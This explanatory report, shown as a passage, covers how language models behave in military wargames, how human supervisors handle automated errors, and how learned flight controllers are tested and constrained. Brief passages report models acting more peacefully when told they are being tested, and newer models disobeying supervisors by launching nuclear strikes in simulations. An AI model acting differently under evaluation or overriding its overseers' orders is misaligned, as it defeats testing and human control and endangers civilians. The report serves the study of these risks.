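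It also changed which facts mattered most. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answer for 17 of the 20 models. With it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. This was mainly because the models gave less weight to success. There was no clear sign that they gave more weight to civilian deaths overall.

Some differences between answers are reasonable. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. The two countries' real doctrines differ, so perhaps the answers should too. But a change in the language of the reasoning does not justify a different answer. Inconsistency is the most secure of the three findings, because separate teams found it by different methods in models from 2024 to mid-2026.

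### Strikes on hospitals and refugee camps

Drinkall's game was designed to measure legal risk. Of the 30 actions, five are strikes on military targets, five are strikes on sites with both military and civilian uses, such as bridges, and five are strikes on civilian sites, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. The main measure is the average number of civilian strikes per game:

civilian target rate = total civilian strikes ÷ number of games

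The rate was 3.47 for Llama 3.1, 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Two-thirds of Llama's games included at least one civilian strike, compared with about a third of GPT-4o's and a sixth of Gemini's. With 30 games for each model, only the gap in rates between Llama and Gemini was clearly larger than chance would explain.

These strikes were rare compared with the number of opportunities. If each country used all three actions on every turn, a game would contain 6 × 14 × 3 = 252 choices. Random choices would produce about 42 civilian strikes, so even Llama avoided them most of the time. But the strikes came in clusters. Gemini's games with any civilian strike averaged more than five of them (0.90 ÷ 0.167), and Llama's were similar. An inspector who watched three or four games without one could conclude that Gemini never attacks civilians.

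Drinkall also gave each strike on a civilian or mixed-use site an expected number of civilian deaths, averaged from three real incidents of the same kind. A strike on a bridge counts as 5 deaths, on a refugee camp as 86 and on a residential area as 221. The average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a short test could miss the worst behaviour.

The law of war binds only people, so a model cannot itself break it. The results show how often a model proposed something that would probably be unlawful if an officer approved it. No officers played the same game, so the results cannot show whether they would have proposed such actions more or less often. Drinkall also admits that the models may have been more aggressive because half of the permitted actions were strikes. The experiment is good evidence that unmodified models of that generation sometimes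 chose plainly unlawful targets, but the exact rates are weak evidence of how a current model, or one adapted for military use, would behave.

### How well the objections hold up

A fair objection is that nothing is at stake in a game, so a model that bombs an imaginary city may be doing what the game seems to require. Touchent had to present the decision as a move in an academic game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. This suggests that games can make models look more aggressive than they would be in use. Chupilkin's result suggests the opposite, since models look more peaceful when they are told they are being tested. Neither researcher observed a model in a real headquarters, so the objection remains unanswered, and it isn't clear whether games overstate or understate how aggressive models would be.

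Studies now largely confirm the objection that results depend on the wording and on the permitted actions, as GPT-5.2's record shows. *Age of LLM* (2026) reports another example. In its two-player strategy game, 46 of 54 matches ended with a nuclear launch, but none ended with launches by both sides. The paper attributes the absence of mutual launches mainly to the rules, under which the victim does not learn of a launch in time to respond. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the models were good at avoiding mutual destruction.

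Jensen and colleagues checked whether their list of options distorted the answers. They added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, and models chose it in 19 per cent of answers about escalation and 39 per cent of answers on other subjects. The models mostly used it to combine the listed options or attach conditions. Only one of the 40 alternatives they proposed across all subjects had a nuclear element. These results partly answer that objection for the benchmark, but the multi-turn games have had no similar check.

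Human players may well escalate in games too. Drinkall cites a hypothesis by Emery (2021) that abstract, computer-assisted war games encourage escalation, including nuclear use, because they hide the human suffering. If so, a language model and a military officer might behave alike in Payne's game. The best test would be to have both play the same game. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) instead compares eight models with what governments did in territorial disputes between 1945 and 2015. This avoids relying on how people behave in games, but the governments, unlike the models, faced real consequences.

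Later studies best answer the complaint that tested models are soon replaced. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that Xu and colleagues (2025) found results similar to Rivera's in 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. Chupilkin's test extends the finding of inconsistency to mid-2026. But it consists of single ratings, so it can't show whether the newest models would still use tactical nuclear weapons in Payne's games or bomb hospitals in Drinkall's.

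### Advising and deciding

An unreliable model is more dangerous as a decider than as an adviser, because a decider acts on whichever answer it produces. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, and would therefore make the threat that often if it had the power to decide. Staff who use it as an adviser can ask the question several times, in different words, and treat disagreement among the answers as a warning.

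A low rate of nuclear use is also more dangerous when a model decides than when it only advises. If Gemini alone decided 40 crises, and each independently carried the 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use that Jensen and colleagues found, it would have a 54 per cent chance (1 − 0.981⁴⁰) of using nuclear weapons at least once. If it only advised, an officer would have to accept its recommendation before it could do any harm.

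Calling a model an adviser does not make its advice more cautious, though. Touchent's prompt addressed the models as strategic advisers, and several recommended a launch almost every time. In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, nuclear threats made up 8 to 22 per cent of escalation answers, depending on the model. The researchers worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem normal to their users.

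Judging what others will do may be a safer task for an adviser. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) describes models that assessed the 2026 war with Iran as it unfolded. They tended to make sober judgements about nuclear weapons, rating their use as highly unlikely and threats to use them as plausible. But when asked whether Iran would formally leave its non-proliferation commitments, some seemed to assume too quickly that the fighting would remove every institutional restraint. An adviser that overestimates how far an enemy will go next can push a commander towards escalation, even if it never recommends escalating.

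All of these experiments used general-purpose models. A military version would have its own instructions, documents and tools, which Jensen and colleagues warn could change its behaviour. An army would therefore have to test the complete system, and test it again whenever someone rewrote the instructions.

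## Whether human supervisors catch machine errors

Having an officer review a language model's advice before anyone acts on it makes people safer only if the officer rejects bad advice. Armies likewise assume that a person supervising an automatic weapon will stop it when it makes a mistake, and official policies that require weapons to leave room for human judgement rely on the same assumption.

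The assumption that human supervisors catch machine errors holds only under four conditions. Supervisors need time to examine the decision. They need information from a source other than the machine, because someone who sees only a symbol labelled "missile" can't discover that the label is wrong. They need enough skill at the task to tell a good output from a bad one. They must also be free to reject the machine's decision. An army can remove that freedom with a procedure that requires staff to follow the software, and whoever wrote the procedure is then at fault for the resulting mistakes.

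Automation that saves labour can weaken these conditions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. With so many fewer people, the corps may lack someone whose knowledge would have exposed a mistake.

### Too much trust and too little

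Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The usual explanation is that accepting the machine's answer takes less effort than checking it. Someone who has checked a hundred correct answers comes to see checking as a waste of time. This may be why a research review quoted by Kahn and colleagues found more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Trust can also come from something unrelated to accuracy, such as a match between the machine's priorities and a medic's.

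Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. People often lose trust in a system after seeing it fail, even if it rarely does. They also become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, and those confident in their own ability may dismiss good advice.

Aversion to machine advice can also kill people. In 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) gives more weight to the choices officials and contractors made when developing the software. Both accounts can be true if the system identified the aircraft correctly but presented the result badly.

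### Nine thousand people and an aeroplane

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both tendencies on 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's features whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was correct.

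People who knew a little about AI followed its advice most. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index from 0 to 1. The chance that people changed their answer after AI advice was 20 per cent at the bottom of the index, rose to 25 per cent, and fell to 16 per cent at the top. They explain this by the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand.

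The fall at the top is less certain than it looks. In the statistical model, B changes the log-odds of switching by

1.289B − 1.547B²

The curve peaks at B = 1.289 ÷ (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. The 16 per cent figure is the curve's value at B = 1, but nobody scored above 0.86, where the curve gives 19 or 20 per cent. The data therefore support a rise followed by a fall, but do not show that experts rely on AI less than complete novices do.

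Switching could also be the right choice, since some of the advice was correct. A better sign of judgement is whether people switched in the right cases. Horowitz and Kahn looked at the switches that either corrected or introduced a mistake among participants who had done badly during practice. The share that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as experience with AI increased.

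Participants relied on advice more when the task was harder, and those who had done worse in practice generally switched more often. This is sensible if the adviser is good, but it also means that people check a machine least when they are least able to notice its mistakes.

### The West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets volunteered after the director of a compulsory course invited 529 of its students. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

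| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easy rounds with AI advice in which the person switched to a wrong answer | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Switched when told the adviser was extensively tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when told the adviser was still in training | 4.6% | 11.4% |

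The estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent are more useful because they cover only rounds in which the advice was wrong. After adjustment for age, sex, practice score and attitudes to AI, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were 0.39 times those of the public (e^−0.937), with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.19 to 0.81. The cadets followed wrong advice less often, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

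The reason is also unclear. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may help. But the public scored 52 per cent in practice rounds, where guessing would give 50, and a person who is guessing has no reason to prefer their own answer to a machine's. Adjusting for practice scores only partly deals with this, because five rounds are a crude measure of skill. Knowledge of AI is not a convincing explanation either. The cadets' average on the index was 0.41, almost exactly where the nine-country curve peaks, although the researchers weighted the index differently this time. The public sample also came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, so a comparison with young Americans tested in the same year as the cadets would remove two other differences.

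The study also reports algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of rounds for both groups. This figure seems to include people who kept their answer because the machine already agreed with them, so it doesn't mean that people rejected nearly half of the good advice. The public sample has 1,592 rounds, about as many as expected if it included every easy round with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45 per cent).

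This is still the most direct evidence on how future officers handle wrong advice from an AI, but the experiment tested a fairly easy kind of supervision. Each cadet judged ten pictures, with every recommendation clearly displayed. A real supervisor might watch a machine for months while it makes almost no mistakes. The experiment also couldn't test errors of omission, because participants could act only after an adviser had made a recommendation.

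### What the Patriot crews could have known

The inquiries into the 2003 Patriot accidents describe how people supervised machines in war. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the British board of inquiry into the first accident. A Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew's screen showed a missile coming straight at the battery, and they fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

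The crew had about one minute to decide, while The Cove gives three minutes for the whole sequence. Waiting would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it when its path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The crew also had very little independent information. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The Tornado's encrypted identification signal had failed without the airmen knowing. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted signal, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The crew therefore received no reply, which seemed to confirm that the object was hostile.

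Training had also not prepared the crew to recognise a false alarm. It had covered threats in general rather than the weapons Iraq had. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track what was in the air had "atrophied".

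*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed the rules of engagement. The crew was free to hold fire, but doing so would have put their lives at risk if the computer was right.

In the second accident, agreement among several people made the mistake worse. According to Central Command's summary, as described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported the F/A-18 as an Iraqi missile, the command centre agreed, and a second battery then reported a missile too. Each group's report made the others "increasingly confident". The two batteries used the same type of radar and software, so their reports did not independently confirm each other.

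According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch. In Hawley's account, the officer there did not realise he was approving anything. Either way, the extra step that commanders had added after the Tornado accident did not prevent the F/A-18 from being shot down.

The Defense Science Board (2005) counted 41,000 coalition flights during the war and nine ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to one per 20,500 flights, so most crews would never have seen the system make such an error. But those shootdowns were among only 11 engagements by American units. A crew's everyday experience with the system was therefore a poor guide to how far to trust it at the moment of firing.

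Armed Forces Journal recounts that the general in charge of air defence artillery complained of a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". He also asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Breaking Defense quotes Hawley's view that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

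*Machine Failing* disputes that a better organisational culture in the Army could have prevented the malfunction, and traces it to a disconnect between the Army's users and the software contractors. The British board's findings support parts of both explanations. The board criticised the training and the computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile, which covered models from all over the world and were much too broad for Iraq. A more alert crew would still have seen the same wrong symbol, and though it might have asked more questions, it had few ways to get answers within a minute.

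### Claims about Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published claims by six unnamed intelligence officers about Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza. The officers said it marked tens of thousands of men as suspected members of armed groups. Some claimed they spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mostly to check that the target was male. They also claimed the army knew from a sample that about 10 per cent of the names were wrong.

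The army rejected this account. It said that it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

Kahn and colleagues also think the claim about seconds of review was probably wrong. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and write that the use of Lavender instead reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders had accepted. They discuss this only in a footnote. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the army's records of who checked what.

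If the officers' claims are true, a list of 1,000 names would include about 100 people wrongly. Checking each target's sex would remove any women but leave every misidentified man, including one who had the same name as a militant. If the version in the footnote is true, commanders made a real decision when they chose the threshold. But a threshold of 90 per cent can still let through up to 100 wrong names in 1,000, even if the confidence scores are accurate. Under both accounts, the safety of the people wrongly listed would depend on how carefully someone examined each name.

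### When a reviewer adds safety

Suppose a machine makes a yes-or-no decision and is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer catches a share c of its errors, but also wrongly overrules a share w of its correct outputs. The pair's error rate is then

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The pair beats the machine alone when the errors that the reviewer removes outnumber those the reviewer adds:

e × c > (1 − e) × w

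which is the same as c ÷ w > (1 − e) ÷ e. If the machine is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, the reviewer's catch rate must be more than nine times the rate of wrong overrulings. If it is wrong in 2 per cent, the catch rate must be more than 49 times as high.

The table shows a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overrules 5 per cent of correct outputs.

| Machine's error rate | Errors in 1,000 decisions, machine alone | Errors with the reviewer |
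|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 | 155 |
| 10% | 100 | 85 |
| 2% | 20 | 57 |

This reviewer nearly halves the errors of the bad machine but almost triples those of the good one, which errs in 2 per cent of cases. The reviewer reduces errors only when the machine's error rate is above w ÷ (c + w), or 7.7 per cent. To reduce the good machine's errors, the reviewer would have to wrongly overrule fewer than about 1.2 per cent of its correct outputs.

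People also check less carefully when a machine is nearly always right, so c tends to fall as the machine improves, even though a better machine requires a better reviewer. This strengthens the case for having the machine refer only its doubtful cases to a person.

The comparison changes if some errors are worse than others. Suppose the machine that errs in 2 per cent of cases makes 1,000 decisions, all of them to attack, and the reviewer can only veto. The reviewer prevents 12 wrongful attacks and blocks 49 justified ones, so the review is worthwhile if carrying out a wrongful attack is more than about four times as bad as blocking a justified one. Many commanders would accept that ratio for an air strike on a house, where they can often attack later, but they may not accept it for shooting down a missile heading towards a city.

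Two of the Patriots' 11 engagements in Iraq were wrong, so c ÷ w had to exceed 9 ÷ 2, or 4.5. If shooting down an aircraft and letting a missile through did equal harm, a more sceptical crew that spared one of the two aircraft but let through one of the nine missiles would have caused the same total harm.

### Remedies

The most popular remedy is to show supervisors the machine's reasons so that they can spot bad ones. A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs make users think critically and check the output themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. An explanation also adds no independent information. The Patriot's computer could have correctly given as its reasons that the object was descending towards the battery and had not answered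 an identification request, and this explanation would probably have made the crew more willing to fire.

Some evidence on displayed confidence comes from the cadets, who switched almost twice as often when they read that an adviser had been extensively tested. But the researchers had chosen at random which advice was correct, so the description was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. The experiment shows that future officers respond to such information, but it doesn't show that the information helps them catch errors. A displayed score can also mislead, as it did with the Air Force's overconfident missile detector.

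Deliberate friction means slowing the user down, for instance by requiring a second approval or by making the user record an answer before seeing the machine's. Every participant in both aircraft experiments recorded an answer first, so the experiments can't show whether doing so helped. In the two Patriot accidents, a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, but the extra step failed to save the F/A-18. Friction is more likely to work if new information arrives during the pause or if the user has to look for some.

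The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training, but accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that a system's interface contributes to automation bias even among users as highly trained as pilots. It recommends keeping the design consistent across upgrades so that experienced users don't misread a changed system.

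Training may reduce over-reliance, but the evidence from a military sample is indirect. Cadets did better than civilians, but the researchers could not randomly assign people to West Point, so something other than training may explain the difference. Planted errors can test whether operators accept everything, and could also train them. This would address the British board's complaint that crews had not practised recognising false alarms. Airports use a similar method, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

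If a machine is wrong once in 200 cases and a supervisor reviews 40 cases a day, the supervisor will see a real error about once a week. Planting two more errors a day would raise the share of errors to about one in 19, giving the supervisor a reason to keep checking. But the supervisor may also become more suspicious of correct outputs, which raises w. With live weapons, the software must remove a planted target before anyone can fire at it. The West Point experiment did not test planted errors, so an army would have to find out whether the benefit of extra vigilance outweighs the harm of extra suspicion.

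Planting known errors in the machine's output would help to measure how often supervisors catch its mistakes. If a crew catches 30 of 50 planted errors, its estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, give or take about 14 percentage points. The army must also count how many correct outputs the crew rejects, since a crew that rejected everything would catch all 50 errors.

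## Testing a learned decision-maker before it is given control

When a machine's error can cause a crash within a second, a supervisor has little chance of catching it, so most checking has to happen before the machine gets control. The US military has tried this in air combat and published some of the details. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which began in 2019, trained software in a simulator and had it flying a real fighter by the end of 2022.

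### From a simulator to a real F-16

ACE started with the dogfight, in which aircraft fight within sight of each other. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope et al., 2021) notes that human pilots also have to master dogfighting manoeuvres before they move on to harder missions. In the AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, eight teams entered agents that flew simulated F-16s against each other.

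Pope's team at Lockheed Martin came second with an agent that had two layers of policies. Each policy in the lower layer practised from its own range of starting positions with its own reward, and so specialised in one part of a fight. The upper policy learned which specialist should fly at each moment. According to *Mastering the Digital Art of War* (2024), the team also used experts' knowledge to shape the rewards. Shaping usually means adding small rewards for progress, because a learner that earns points only for winning may go a long time without any. The training method, maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, increases the expected total of

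reward + α × entropy of the policy's choice

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible actions. A larger α keeps the learner trying varied manoeuvres for longer, so it is less likely to settle early on a poor one. Corbett's simulated squad probably did settle early on a poor manoeuvre.

After Heron Systems won the AlphaDogfight tournament, its agent beat an F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator (DARPA, *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis*, 2020). The pilot had flown the F-16 for more than 2,000 hours (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial*). But the agent had perfect information about both aircraft, which is never available in combat (Aviation Today, 2020). Part of its advantage may therefore have come from the simulator's data rather than from better decisions.

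The first real flights took place in December 2022 in the X-62A VISTA, a modified two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. Four organisations flew their agents against simulated opponents with simulated weapons. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but some differences from the simulator. Because the X-62A carried a safety pilot who could take control, the programme had been able to skip a planned phase with small-scale aircraft, which saved a year or more.

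In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team progressed from defensive to offensive manoeuvres, then to nose-to-nose passes as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was the closing speed, aircraft 2,000 feet apart on a collision course would have hit each other in about 1.1 seconds. A safety pilot who waited until that distance to react would probably have been too late.

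Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software, an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight. The safety pilots could switch off the AI independently. Kohler writes that they never had to during the dogfights, a statement that doesn't cover the other flights.

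The Air Force presented these flights as evidence of safety and did not announce who won. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, as saying that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". Outsiders don't have the test's structure or scores, so they can't tell how much of that success would carry over to a real fight.

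### What has followed

The X-62A has since flown agents with other tasks, including one that evades missiles. Lockheed Martin announced those flights in February 2026, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force’s X-62A Aircraft Hosts Lockheed Martin’s Tactical AI*. Defence Industry Europe reports that students at the Air Force Test Pilot School flew the agent through more than 100 test points, which are planned checks under set conditions. They also assessed software that measures how closely a flight matches the simulator's prediction. A test team could use such a measure to detect simulator errors before they cause an accident.

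In an April 2026 test, an AI agent used a real infrared sensor to intercept a T-38 training jet 27 times in eight flights. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) explains that earlier agents had relied heavily on simulated sensor data. In Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026), a vice-president of the company claims that its AI can do this "effectively and reliably", but the release doesn't give the number of attempts.

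Kohler's later article, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, describes a parallel test of an outside developer's agent and of safety rules that keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its users. These rules will matter more on the Collaborative Combat Aircraft that the Air Force is developing, because those aircraft have no cockpit for a safety pilot. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test* describes them as semi-autonomous aircraft that take direction from crewed fighters.

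### What each stage of testing adds

The tests follow an order in which each stage replaces something simulated with something real.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The software | Bad tactics, over thousands of fights |
| Hardware in the loop | The aircraft's computers, which receive simulated signals | Delays and faulty connections |
| Flight with a safety pilot | The aircraft, the air and perhaps the sensors | Errors in the simulator |
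| Flight within wider limits | The same, with closer passes or less predictable opponents | Failures that cautious flights don't provoke |

In ACE, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory wrote the software that connects the agents to the X-62A. The laboratory says it also simulated the weapons and monitored the safety and training rules in software before flights.

A team can also split a stage of testing into smaller steps. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the risks of a flight test in which a neural network flies a wingman, an aircraft that follows a leader. The wingman would first follow signals from a simulated leader, which costs less than flying a second aircraft and removes the risk of hitting it. The second aircraft would join later.

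Imaginary targets can also show which part of a system is at fault. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), a learned controller for a small interceptor did badly in its first real flights. The researchers couldn't tell whether the controller had failed to adapt to real flight or the vision system had failed to find the target. They gave the controller the position of a target that existed only in software, and it could intercept that target, which showed that it had adapted well enough.

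The same flights exposed a gap in the training. In the simulator, an engagement ended when the interceptor reached its target, so the controller had not been trained for what came next. In real flight, the aircraft flew through the imaginary target and, in three of six engagements, turned violently to get it back in view.

Other aircraft are even harder to simulate than the air. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) trained drones by racing them against each other. This method transferred to real drones better than the alternative, with fewer collisions. The researchers still found it hard to predict how a policy would do against new opponents, because its performance depends on how the other drone behaves. Prediction is harder still in air combat, where the opponent also hides its intentions and fires back.

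### Run-time assurance

A test team can make an untested controller less dangerous by putting a simpler program between it and the aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes how this program monitors the aircraft and intervenes near a safety limit. Designers build the program separately from the main controller, so they don't need to consider how that controller works. Some versions switch to a backup controller, and others gradually correct the main controller's commands.

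Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, flew a gradual version on the X-62A in September 2024. It needs a mathematical model of the aircraft's motion, a limit such as a minimum altitude, and a backup manoeuvre, in this case a level 180-degree turn. It then repeats four steps throughout the flight:

1. It reads the aircraft's position, speed and attitude.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would take if the backup manoeuvre began now.
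3. It finds the smallest distance from the limit along that path, and checks that the path ends in a safe condition.
4. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup command, giving the backup more weight as the margin shrinks.

An aircraft that is 1,000 feet above the minimum altitude but would lose 700 feet while pulling out of a dive has a margin of 300 feet, not 1,000. The mixture is

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−β × margin)

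Here β sets how early the backup begins to matter. Take β = 0.01 per foot, a pilot who is pushing the nose down with a command of 0.5 g, and a backup that wants 2 g to pull up:

| Margin | Weight of the backup (λ) | Resulting command |
|---|---|---|
| 300 feet | 0.05 | 0.57 g |
| 50 feet | 0.61 | 1.41 g |
| 0 feet | 1 | 2 g |

Far from the limit, the pilot hardly notices the program. At the limit, the backup has full control, and Singletary and colleagues prove that the modelled aircraft then can't cross the limit. The proof doesn't depend on who or what gives the first command, so it would still apply after someone retrained a learned controller.

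The flights tested this with a human pilot instead of an AI. Over five flights and 14 test points, the pilot tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed within its altitude limits and never crossed the geofence, a boundary set on the map. Singletary and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate, but the aircraft exceeded the g limits by fractions of a g. The program had kept its own commands within the limits, but the real aircraft responded in a more complicated way than the model.

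The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. Singletary and colleagues cite research showing that simple models can still give practical assurances, and the altitude and geofence results support this. However, there were only fourteen test points, and Singletary runs a company that develops this kind of safety technology.

Avoiding other aircraft is more difficult. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested collision avoidance in a simulation, with a neural network flying a model of the X-62A towards another aircraft. Guaranteeing separation requires knowing the other aircraft's position and some limit on how it can move. A friendly aircraft can transmit its position, but an enemy won't, and may try to cause a collision or force the backup manoeuvre.

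No version of this method can guarantee that the aircraft attacks the right target. The program can enforce a minimum altitude because the altimeter gives a number to compare with the limit and there is a manoeuvre that keeps the aircraft above it. No instrument measures whether another aircraft is hostile, so the program would depend on a classifier, like the software meant to stop a drone from attacking ambulances. Holding fire isn't always a safe backup either, because the other aircraft may be about to shoot.

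The program can still enforce a ban on firing outside a certain area. ACE tested its agents on weapons zones and clear lines of fire. According to the Pentagon's update, quoted by DefenseScoop, this happened "in advance of formal verification methods", so the agents' compliance was shown in tests but not formally proved.

### Three divided by the number of trials

For everything that lies beyond a proof, the evidence is a count of trials and failures. Suppose the true failure rate is p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

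(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The approximation is too high for very small n, so the table uses the exact formula.

| Trials without a failure | Number | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's wins against the pilot | 5 | 45% |
| Singletary's test points, ignoring the small g overshoots | 14 | 19% |
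| Intercepts of the T-38, if every attempt succeeded | 27 | 10.5% |
| Enough to support 1% | 300 | 1% |
| Enough to support 0.1% | 3,000 | 0.1% |

The agent that won 5–0 could still lose more than four fights in ten. The 27 intercepts are compatible with a failure rate of one in ten, so they are weak evidence that the system is reliable. The evidence may be weaker still, because intercepts in the same flight share the weather, the target and any sensor fault. If all the intercepts in a flight would succeed or fail together, there were only eight independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 31 per cent.

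At a rate of 27 intercepts in eight flights, 300 intercepts would take about 90 flights and 3,000 would take about 890. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 per cent to 1.6 per cent. To bring it back to 1 per cent, the team would need about 474 trials in total, with no further failures.

### Why a new version needs new trials

The formula applies only if every trial tests the same system. If a team runs 3,000 trials without a failure but spreads them evenly over 20 versions of the software, the last version has had only 150 trials, which gives an upper bound of 2 per cent. Retraining a network, or repairing it after a failure, can change its response to any input, including inputs that the old version handled correctly. ACE's 21 flights, with their many software changes, are therefore much weaker evidence about the final version than 21 flights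 of that version would be.

Earlier trials are still useful because they test the aircraft, the connections and the safety rules, and engineers can rerun old cases to look for new mistakes. But the engineers can't simply add the old successes to the new count.

An air force cannot assume that a test result for a learned policy will still hold when another part of the system changes, even if the policy itself stays the same. *BVR Sim* (2026), a simulator for long-range air combat, took a policy trained only on the F-16 and tested it in four other types of aircraft. A separate controller turned the policy's choices into movements of each aircraft. With suitable controller settings, the policy won 80 per cent of its fights in the F-22, but with the F-16's settings it won none of 960.

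Wartime fights also break the assumption that trials are independent, because the enemy chooses each one after studying the last. Suppose a controller loses whenever an opponent approaches at one unusual combination of angle and speed. If this happens once in 3,000 random fights, a test of 300 fights has a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and a test of 3,000 still has a 37 per cent chance. An enemy who discovers the weakness will approach that way every time, raising the failure rate from one in 3,000 to nearly 100 per cent.

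More random trials can't solve this problem. Testers have to search for the weakness as an enemy would.

### Attacking the machine first

*White paper* (2026), on moving civilian research into defence, argues that validation under normal conditions provides no evidence of how a model behaves when an adversary is active. It recommends using software to search a simulator for conditions in which a system fails. This finds rare failures far more efficiently than random sampling, but the proportion of failures it finds doesn't estimate how often they would occur.

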